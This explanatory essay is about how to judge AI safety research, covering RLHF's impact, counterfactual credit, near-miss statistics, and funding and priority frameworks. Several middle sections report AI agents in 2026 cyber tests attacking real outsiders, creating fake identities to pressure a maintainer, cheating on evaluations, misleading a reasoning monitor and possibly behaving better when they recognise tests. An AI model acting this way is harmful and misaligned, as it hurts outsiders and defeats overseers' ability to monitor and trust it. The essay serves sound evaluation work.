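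Critics objected that this approach could rule out the most important discoveries. One commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone uses within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability has overheads that black-box methods don't. If researchers judge both by performance on the same task, they will keep whatever improves the score and neglect work that improves understanding.

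The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because it's the work they enjoy most. It also argues that understanding can be tested. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who hadn't been told what it was tried to find it. Anyone who claims to understand a model should be able to pass a test like this, or at least make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

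This seems a reasonable answer for long-running research. It's less convincing for a new idea, which may lose to a mature alternative at first because few people have worked on it. An evaluator should therefore ask what the researchers promised. If they promised a better misuse detector, it should beat a linear probe. Failing to beat a probe matters much less if they promised understanding, but they should then be able to say what they can now predict.

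### From a safety paper to ChatGPT

A method can beat the alternatives and still achieve nothing if no company uses it. Learning from human feedback, by contrast, is probably the most widely adopted method to come out of AI safety research.

Academics had trained simple programs with human feedback since the 2000s. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worried that people often can't write down exactly what they want, so an AI system might pursue a badly written goal. They had a person watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one each time, rather than write out a goal. After about 900 choices, the robot had learned to do a backflip.

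OpenAI then applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly with human feedback, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, released that November, and competitors also adopted the method.

It's harder to say how much of this was a safety success. Developers use human feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but also to make them more helpful, and people tend to prefer competent answers. Ren and colleagues looked at two benchmarks of how much people like a model's answers and found that scores had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with ability. A company could therefore do well on either benchmark without making its model any safer.

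### Credit for arriving early

When companies adopt a new method, the research behind it deserves credit only for the benefit they wouldn't have had otherwise, because someone else might have developed the same method. Suppose a method prevents 5 units of harm a month, and companies use it for 36 months before something better replaces it. It prevents 5 × 36 = 180 units in total. But if another team would have produced it six months later, the research deserves credit only for the first six months, or 5 × 6 = 30 units.

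The answer depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise:

| Without this research | Credit, in units of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Another team produces the method 6 months later | 30 |
| The same, but companies use a weaker method in the meantime that prevents 3 units a month | 12 |
| Nobody produces it during the 36 months | 180 |
| A 70% chance that another team produces it 6 months later, and a 30% chance that nobody does | 75 |

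The last row is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 180. More than two thirds of the expected credit comes from the less likely possibility, so it's risky to assume that a popular method was inevitable.

Credits of this kind can't be added together. Suppose the method needed both the researchers who invented it and an engineer who persuaded a company to use it, and the absence of either one would have delayed it by six months. Each can truthfully say that 30 units of harm would have occurred without them, but together they prevented 30, not 60. A funder who supported both and added up their reports would count the same benefit twice.

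Evaluators can't observe how much later a method would have arrived without the research being judged, but they can check whether other teams were close to developing it and whether companies would have wanted it for commercial reasons. A method that makes a product more popular would probably have come soon anyway, but one that only costs a company money, such as a filter that blocks some paying customers, might not have.

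### Whether human feedback sped up AI

Critics of learning from human feedback say that it did harm as well as good. It helped turn language models that were awkward to use into ChatGPT, whose popularity drew investment into AI and intensified competition between companies. That may have left less time to make later systems safe.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 essay on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Christiano replied that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as supervising an AI system on tasks that people can't judge. Christiano argued that RLHF's commercial effect was modest, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would increasingly have developed RLHF for their own reasons. Christiano also argued that holding it back might have led people to underestimate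 what models could do, with a more sudden jump in capabilities later. Christiano didn't defend all RLHF research, and warned against treating every improvement in the method as progress on safety.

The argument that companies would have developed a method anyway reduces both the blame and the credit its inventors deserve. If the method would have arrived six months later without them, they are responsible only for the good and bad effects of having it six months early. Suppose that in the example above, early arrival also caused 2 units of harm a month by speeding up AI. Over six months, that would be 12 units, leaving a net credit of 18.

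The harm and the benefit might not last equally long. If ChatGPT's early success permanently moved AI progress forward by six months, every later system, including the dangerous ones, would arrive sooner. That would matter less if safety research moved forward by the same amount. Christiano's defence therefore depends on whether researchers used the extra time to make progress on the harder problems.

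The charge is plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect was. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and we can't tell how popular it would have been if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good answers.

### The 2026 dispute over whether the field changed anything

The same problem came up on a larger scale in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. A former journalist who in 2015 had criticised the movement's interest in AI wrote that the criticism had been a mistake, because the people worried about AI had been right about how important it would become. A commenter accepted that they had predicted well, but saw little evidence that they had changed anything.

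The sceptic argued that films such as *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous AI long before the field was well known, and that companies would have studied interpretability and control anyway because customers want products they can understand and rely on. The sceptic also couldn't name a breakthrough by either the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Redwood Research, two long-standing research groups. On this view, the movement might have done more good by sticking to causes such as malaria nets.

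Defenders listed what the field had built, including better-staffed government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and programmes that train new researchers. They also argued that Redwood's work on control, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, probably wouldn't have happened so soon without the group.

Another participant pointed out that most of these replies didn't address the objection. Institutes and training programmes are outputs, and the sceptic had asked whether they reduced harm and whether they would have existed anyway. One defender answered that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a fair reason not to expect proof of prevented disasters, but it isn't evidence that the field's work will prevent any.

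Someone else went further, suggesting that the early AI safety community made matters worse. Its members helped introduce DeepMind's founders to each other and supported the founding of OpenAI, which may have started the race to build advanced AI sooner. Others credited the community with indirect benefits, such as the large share of their wealth that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away.

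Evidence from outside the dispute casts some doubt on the claim that companies would have done the same work anyway. If commercial pressure were enough, competing companies should have similar safeguards, but FAR.AI's tests found that some leading models were far easier to break than others. Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies differed in safety even when they scored similarly on tests of knowledge. Something other than ability and the market seems to matter, though it could be a company's leadership or its fear of lawsuits as easily as the influence of safety researchers.

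Tracing one method at a time would be more informative than arguing about the whole field. Researchers could record when a safety group first published a method, when each company adopted it, and whether any company had developed it independently. If companies with few links to the field adopted the method at about the same time as the others, it would probably have been adopted without the field's work. If they adopted it two years later, the field may have sped up adoption by up to two years at the companies that followed its work.

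## Judging work on harms that have not yet occurred

Researchers can trace which companies adopted a method, but adoption doesn't show that the method works. They could look for a fall in losses if the method targeted a common harm such as fraud, but there are no losses to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as AI agents escaping human control.

### Why quiet years settle so little

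Suppose the yearly risk of some AI catastrophe is 1%, and a line of research would halve it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the research doesn't work and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, if it does. We should expect a quiet decade either way. The problem is much smaller for common harms:

| Yearly risk without the research | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance if the research halves the risk |
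|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% | 78% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

At an annual risk of 1%, someone who starts out 50% confident that the research works should be about 51% confident after ten years without the harm. They would need about 580 such years to become 95% confident on that evidence alone. Even if the research works, the chance of going that long without the harm is only about 5%.

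A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't be conclusive either. The chance of at least one within ten years is 9.6% if the research doesn't work and 4.9% if it does, so a catastrophe would lower the person's confidence that the research works from 50% to about 34%.

These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same every year. If early AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, years without one provide no evidence about later systems. Readiness is therefore hard to use as a standard of success, and evaluators look for events that happen more often than the catastrophe.

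### Counting attempts as well as effects

When software blocks an AI agent's forbidden action, nobody is harmed, but the attempt is evidence of what the agent might do if the block failed. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) counted attempts and effects in a simulated bank in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment into several. Two open-weight models received the same requests with and without the ability to make transfers.

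Llama 3.1 broke no rules when it could only write answers, but it often broke them once it could make transfers. In scenarios that required some arithmetic first, it attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time and completed one 41% of the time.

Yu and colleagues conclude that blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts, but their figures can't show this. The 82% comes from runs in which the software blocked forbidden transfers, and the 41% comes from separate runs in which it let them through. The software blocked nothing in the second set, so the gap must have another cause. The researchers turned off randomness and used identical prompts, yet in their example the model tried to send $2,000 at once in one set and made two transfers of $1,000 in the other.

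An evaluator who checked only the account balances after the blocking runs would have found no violations, although the model had attempted them 82% of the time.

Counting attempts also gives researchers more data than counting successes. Suppose agents attempt a forbidden action in 10% of runs, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The formula used earlier for uplift trials gives about 435 runs per group to detect a halving of the attempt rate, but about 47,000 to detect a halving of the success rate.

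However, a forbidden $2,000 transfer is far less serious than a catastrophe. A training method might halve this kind of rule-breaking without affecting the behaviour that would lead to a catastrophe. The experiment also covered only one task and two models, both far behind the best of 2026.

### The near miss of July 2026

A near miss is closer to the harm. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, which had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

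According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

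Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Unlike most records of real misuse, this assessment includes the total number of runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a range of roughly 10% to 35% for the true rate, but they weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

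The 21% also applies only to unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the model's filters, which would have been on for customers, were off.

It is also hard to tell how close a near miss came to causing harm. Suppose agents attempt 100 attacks a year. If human reviewers miss one in 100, we should expect about one successful attack a year, but if they miss one in 10,000, we should expect about one a century. A record of only a few failed attempts is consistent with either miss rate.

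Near misses, like misuse, go uncounted unless someone looks for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search had overlooked some records, and a fourth incident turned up later. In one of the four, which went well beyond a near miss, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

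Milder behaviour may give earlier warning. On July 21, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Four days later, the unsanctioned actions in its tests began. In hindsight the cheating looks like a warning, but to use cheating to predict incidents, evaluators would need to know how often it isn't followed by anything worse.

### Replaying an incident

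Investigators can learn more from a near miss if they can rerun it with one thing changed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did this for AISI's most serious case. They simulated the moment just before the attack, then edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

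After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run, so missing information can't fully explain the behavior. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs. The model also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, but many human programmers use such assistants.

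A replay can also test safeguards that weren't running at the time. Anthropic gave the record of its Mythos 5 incident to a monitor, an AI system that reads what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning described its targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Many safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading models' reasoning, but in this case the reasoning misled the monitor.

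### Whether tests before release predict what happens after it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The incidents of summer 2026 are an example. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, although it had seen milder forms. It had never tested a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

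Developers can try to narrow the gap by building tests from what models have done in real use or in real incidents. AISI and Anthropic both did this with the summer's incidents, and they tested three of the same models:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took severely harmful actions (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
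| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

Mythos 5 did much worse than the two newer models in both tests, but the tests gave different rates of misbehavior for the newer models. These rates could both be right, because the tests used different scenarios and definitions of harm. Evaluators can trust such tests more to rank models than to estimate how often a model would attack someone in real use.

A low rate can also have a less reassuring cause. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's test, but it reasoned mainly that an attack would run into practical obstacles, so it might try if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5, by contrast, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

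Models that recognise tests are a bigger problem. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning only 2% of the time that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the fall in attacks.

If a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and Opus 5 is otherwise exactly like Mythos 5, then Opus 5 would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to explain the fall in the attack rate from 60% to 1%. That is very high, so some of the improvement may be real, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

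A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Some of them might have stopped if the targets had been real. But Mythos 5 had given the same justification when its targets were real.

Evaluators can measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, alongside how it behaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether models would sabotage safety research. Evaluators can also suppress that recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check the tests themselves, they can predict how often a released model will do something mildly bad, such as claiming to have finished a task it hasn't, and then count the cases in real use. If the tests can't predict common behaviour,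 evaluators have little reason to rely on them for rare behaviour.

### Forecasting the effect of a delay

Forecasters can estimate effects that no test can measure. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

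The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

The group expected more from another Anthropic commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next ones. The group forecast that continuing these waits throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures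 Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for the group's forecast.

Such forecasts are useful for comparing policies, because the same errors may affect each estimate. They are much harder to check than a weather forecast, because nobody will see when dangerous capabilities would have arrived without the delay, just as nobody can see when a method would have arrived without its developers. Even when a trial can check a forecast, experts may be far off, as the virologists were about the Active Site trial.

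The two to three days also don't measure whether the delay achieved its purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. An outsider could check that improvement more easily than the forecast, by having the same red team attack Anthropic's security before and after the delay.

### What developers would use in an emergency

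Some years ago Paul Christiano suggested another way to judge work on future risks, by asking which techniques developers would use if progress unexpectedly sped up and AI became dangerous.

Christiano's own answer began with learning from human feedback, partly because the large laboratories already knew how to use it. He also expected some benefit from training models against attacks and from research on having AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers. He saw a modest chance that interpretability would reveal a serious problem in time for developers to change course. He thought general arguments about how AI might deceive people could also help, by making staff more likely to notice signs of deception.

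The question is useful because a funder can answer it before a disaster happens. The funder can ask which companies have a technique working, how long the others would need to install it, and whether it has been tried on their largest models. A paper that nobody has turned into a working tool would count for little.

This is also the question's main weakness. As Christiano acknowledged, the question favours work that changes what the largest laboratories do, while most research helps indirectly, for example by making later techniques easier to develop. A theory that needs five more years of work would get no credit, even if it turned out to be essential.

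Developers may also leave out a technique that they have ready. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had built some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, mainly because employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. A good answer to Christiano's question therefore has to consider how much a technique reduces usability and how much money or time it takes.

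*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, so presumably doesn't think the techniques available today are good enough.

### Whether this work can be shown to fail

Critics object that work on future catastrophes can never be shown to fail, because researchers call for more research when a model misbehaves in a test and say that it may have recognised the test when it behaves well. AISI's results lend some support to this objection. The attack rate fell from 60% to 1% or less in newer Anthropic models, but the researchers still couldn't conclude that alignment had improved.

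Defenders reply that a funder who waits for outcomes will have to wait until the catastrophe happens. The 580 years in the earlier example support them, because a funder who insisted on that kind of evidence would probably see a disaster first. Anthropic calls the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots" and argues that the same faults could do far more harm in more capable systems.

The defenders are right that demanding outcomes here makes no sense, and the critics' complaint is too broad because some of this work has already failed visibly. Anthropic's audits missed a serious problem, and its monitor missed about 99% of the actions in the worst incident. However, these failures came to light only because something went wrong. Researchers could have said beforehand which results would count against the audits or the monitor, but nobody did.

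### What a fair test in advance would require

A fair test compares models that differ only in the method being judged. Anthropic came close to this when it continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of alignment tasks. An AI grader scored how much each model distorted its reasoning to justify its preferred action, from 1 (best) to 10. The model with the extra tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

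That is encouraging, but Anthropic had built the 12 test scenarios to bring out this fault in Mythos 5 and its other released models. Scenarios chosen because one model does badly on them will tend to make any other model look better by comparison. New scenarios that neither model had influenced would give a fairer result.

The test also has to be able to detect the problem. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight released Anthropic models attacked. Anthropic also tested a model it had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards, and that model attacked in 38% of runs. This showed that the simulation could provoke an attack, which makes the released models' lack of attacks more informative.

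Finally, the researchers have to commit to a result that would count as failure. For a training method meant to stop agents from attacking outsiders, they could register this claim:

> In 500 new scenarios written by an independent team, the model trained with this method will attempt an attack at most half as often as the same model trained without it. The same must hold when researchers suppress both models' ability to recognise tests, or the claim fails. The test counts only if at least 20% of the scenarios elicit an attack from a model trained to cheat.

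If the untrained model attacked in about 10% of scenarios, 500 scenarios would be enough to detect a drop to 5%, but not to confirm that the rate had fallen by at least half. To confirm that, the researchers would need either many more scenarios or a method that cut the rate by much more than half.

Passing the test would be evidence only about present models in situations that the independent team thought of, so the researchers would have to repeat it on each more capable model. If the method cut attacks by 80% on one model, 60% on the next and 30% on the one after that, a funder would have good reason to look for a different method before a catastrophe occurred.

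## Choosing among research directions

A funder usually has more candidates than money. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60. Such projects address different harms, and the funder has to compare them before any results exist. It can ask the same questions about each one:

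- How much harm does the research address?
- How much progress would extra work bring (tractability)?
- How little do others already spend on it (neglectedness)?
- How likely is it that someone will adopt the results?
- Would companies do the work anyway, or would more capable models solve the problem without it?
- Will the results arrive before people need them?
- Could the results show that the approach has failed?

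Existing evidence can answer some of these questions. Investigations of real misuse show which kinds of safeguard failure lead to harm, and the correlation between a safety benchmark and general ability gives some indication of whether making models bigger will be enough to solve the problem.

When companies are likely to adopt the results of a research direction, there is often less need for others to pursue it, because the companies might have funded the work themselves. A company that would install a new filter, for example, might also have paid for the research behind it.

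Timing can rule out a project that looks good otherwise. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months. Once a closed model can help with some attack, an open-weight model may be able to do the same within a year. Research grants often last longer. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, calls for projects of one to three years. A project that begins when the closed model appears could finish too late to help with the first such open-weight model, though it might still help with later ones. The funder should therefore count only the harm that will remain to be prevented when the results are ready.

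### The gain from extra money

Funders who want to put numbers on these questions often start with importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first combined the three around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version. It splits the good done by each extra pound into parts that are easier to estimate:

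good done ÷ extra £ = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % added to resources) × (% added to resources ÷ extra £)

The percentages cancel, so the right side equals the left. Multiplying both sides by the extra money gives:

gain = harm addressed × share of the problem solved per 1% added × percentage added

The last term accounts for neglectedness. An extra £1 million increases spending by 20% in a field that spends £5 million a year, but by only 1% in a field that spends £100 million. The results also only help if somebody adopts them and nobody else would have produced them, so we multiply the gain by the chance of each.

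*Against neglectedness* argues that people who use the framework give neglectedness too much weight. An area may be neglected because it is hopeless. *Evaluation Frameworks* calls the three factors a proxy for how much good a funder's extra money will do. If the funder can estimate that directly, for example by working out what five more testers would find in a year, it doesn't need to know how much everyone else spends.

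The formula also works badly for very new areas. If nobody works on a problem yet, any spending is an infinite percentage increase. And the usual assumption that the first pounds do the most good fails when useful research requires a minimum amount of money. If the smallest useful experiment on training data costs £3 million, a grant of £1 million achieves nothing by itself.

### Two ways to spend £1 million

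Suppose a funder is choosing between better filters for closed models and safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them from open-weight models. The numbers are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary units.

| | Filters for closed models | Safeguards for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | 100 | 100 |
| Current spending per year | £100 million | £5 million |
| Increase from an extra £1 million | 1% | 20% |
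| Share of the problem solved per 1% added | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Chance of adoption | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance that nobody would do it anyway | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gain | 0.018 | 0.064 |

For the filters, the gain is 100 × 0.1% × 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. For the open-weight safeguards, it is 100 × 0.02% × 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064, or about 3.6 times as much.

Adoption and the chance that nobody else would do the work barely affect this ranking, because their product is 0.18 for the filters and 0.16 for the open-weight safeguards. The open-weight safeguards rank higher because so little money goes to them now, even though each 1% of extra resources solves only a fifth as much of the problem as it does for the filters.

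*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives a way to check whether the tractability figures are reasonable. It suggests that doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, but only about 1% where progress is slow. If progress continued at the rates in the table, doubling would solve 10% of the filter problem, which is at the bottom of the easy range, and 2% of the open-weight problem, which is close to the figure for slow progress.

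The evidence on open-weight safeguards is mixed. Filtering the training data made small models resist 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous material, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that the best methods for removing knowledge after training resist only several hundred steps. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* still treats the existence of feasible solutions as an open question.

If the true tractability were a quarter of the assumed figure, the open-weight gain would be 0.016 and the filters would rank higher. The filters would also rank higher if current spending on open-weight safeguards were £18 million instead of £5 million, or if the funder had overestimated tractability and adoption by a factor of two each.

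Critics say such calculations give false precision, since a result like 0.064 looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. The funder can respond by estimating how likely the ranking is to be wrong. Suppose it is 90% sure that its tractability estimate for open-weight safeguards is within a factor of ten of the true value, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the other inputs are correct, there is about an 18% chance that filters are the better choice. The funder can reasonably act on the ranking at that level of risk while continuing to check it. Errors in the other inputs would make the risk higher.

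Harm may be no easier to estimate. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if organisations and governments made pragmatic efforts to prevent it. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. The risks surely overlap, but the estimates still give a funder little help in deciding which harm to address first, because every risk looks alarming.

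### What a measurement is worth

Since so much depends on tractability, the funder could spend its £1 million on measuring it. A study might find out how much effort it takes to strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and how many misusers would make that effort.

Suppose the true tractability is equally likely to be the assumed figure or a quarter of it, and another funder is about to spend £3 million on filters but will move the money to open-weight safeguards if the study finds the higher figure. In that case, each £1 million moved gains 0.064 − 0.018 = 0.046. The study has an even chance of gaining 3 × 0.046 = 0.138, so it is worth about 0.07. Paying for open-weight safeguards directly would be worth 0.04 on average, halfway between 0.064 and 0.016.

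Those figures ignore diminishing returns. An extra £3 million would increase spending on open-weight safeguards by 60%, and the last pounds would probably achieve less than the first. If every successive 1% increase in spending solves the same amount of the problem, the study is still worth slightly more than direct funding, at about 0.048 compared with about 0.037.

Nearly all of the study's value comes from changing how the other funder spends its money. If the study could influence only where the first funder spends its next £1 million, it would be worth about 0.001. Without the study, the first funder would choose open-weight safeguards and gain 0.04 on average. The study would let it choose correctly each time, raising the average gain to 0.041 (the average of 0.064 and 0.018). Before paying for a study, a funder should ask other funders and developers which result would change their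 plans. If none of them can name such a result, the money would do more good elsewhere.

### What experts ranked highest

A funder can ask specialists instead of making its own estimates. In *Expert Survey*, produced for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

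The respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact). The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a promise score of up to 25.

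| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
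| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 6 to 7 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

The survey answers only some of a funder's questions. The tractability statement specifies a fixed sum, so a well-informed respondent should already have allowed for current spending, and a funder who multiplied the score by neglectedness would count that spending twice. Respondents rate importance on the assumption that someone implements the solutions, so the score doesn't reflect the chance of adoption. Neither statement covers whether companies would do the work anyway. For example, developers already run many tests for dangerous abilities, although O'Brien and colleagues consider that work underfunded.

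It is also hard to tell from the scores how much harm research in each area would prevent. Someone who strongly agrees that an area matters may be more confident than someone who agrees, without expecting the research to prevent more harm. The 15 most promising areas had similar scores, between 17 and 21.25, but the harm prevented could differ by a factor of ten.

Each area received so few ratings that one person can change the order. If one of the three people who gave ability forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have fallen from first place to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and tell readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

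Tests, detection and monitoring made up nine of the 15 most promising areas, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn came near the bottom. The wording may partly explain this, since respondents had to judge whether $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years. Researchers can count new tests much more easily than they can measure progress towards a theory that might take ten years, even if the theory would eventually prevent more harm. Tests prevent harm only if somebody acts on the results.

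One respondent had a different worry about the top-ranked area, that research on forecasting new abilities might help developers create them. A funder should subtract any such harm from the expected gain.

Security work had some of the largest gaps between importance and tractability. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, also found that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for these areas. A low score at $10 million is therefore a reason for a small funder to support other work, but a government could still decide to fund these areas.

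### When experts share the same mistakes

O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited lead authors of important papers in each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best. This gets informed answers, but people tend to think their own field matters. The researchers see a strong signal in the 52 of 53 respondents who named at least one area as both important and tractable, but few specialists are likely to call their own work unimportant or hopeless.

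Experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues may also make the same mistakes. If *n* experts' errors have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 16 people who rated hidden abilities would be worth about 2.9 independent experts. A hundred people would be worth only 3.3, so inviting more of the same kind of expert would hardly help. A funder would learn more from people whose errors have different causes, such as fraud investigators or hospital security staff. It could also ask each expert for a dated prediction, like those forecasters made for the Active Site trial, and later give more weight to the experts who were right.

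### What public agendas can tell a funder

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) appeared in the same month as the IAPS survey. It grouped research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, but didn't rank the directions. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the July 2026 update, including staff of competing AI companies. The organisers drafted it from existing reports and revised it over several rounds of comments. They added societal resilience as a fourth area because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

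An agenda made this way is good evidence of what rivals can agree on. The 2026 version identifies some research that companies could share without losing much competitive advantage, such as filters that remove weapons instructions and child sexual abuse material from training data. But contributors may drop ideas they disagree on during the revisions, and the agenda lists so many priorities that it can't help a funder decide what to leave out.

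The update is more helpful in identifying where research isn't the main obstacle. For child sexual abuse material, it describes the science as comparatively mature but says common standards and adoption are lacking. It also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In the worked example, doubling the chance that developers adopt open-weight safeguards, from 0.2 to 0.4, would double the gain without any new discovery. A funder might therefore do better to pay engineers to turn a known method into a tool that small developers can install in a day.

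UK AISI is more explicit about how it chooses research areas. It considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to work on solutions. The last factor helps it avoid work that others could do equally well. But outsiders can't fully check how AISI applies these factors, because it keeps some of its methods and objectives secret.

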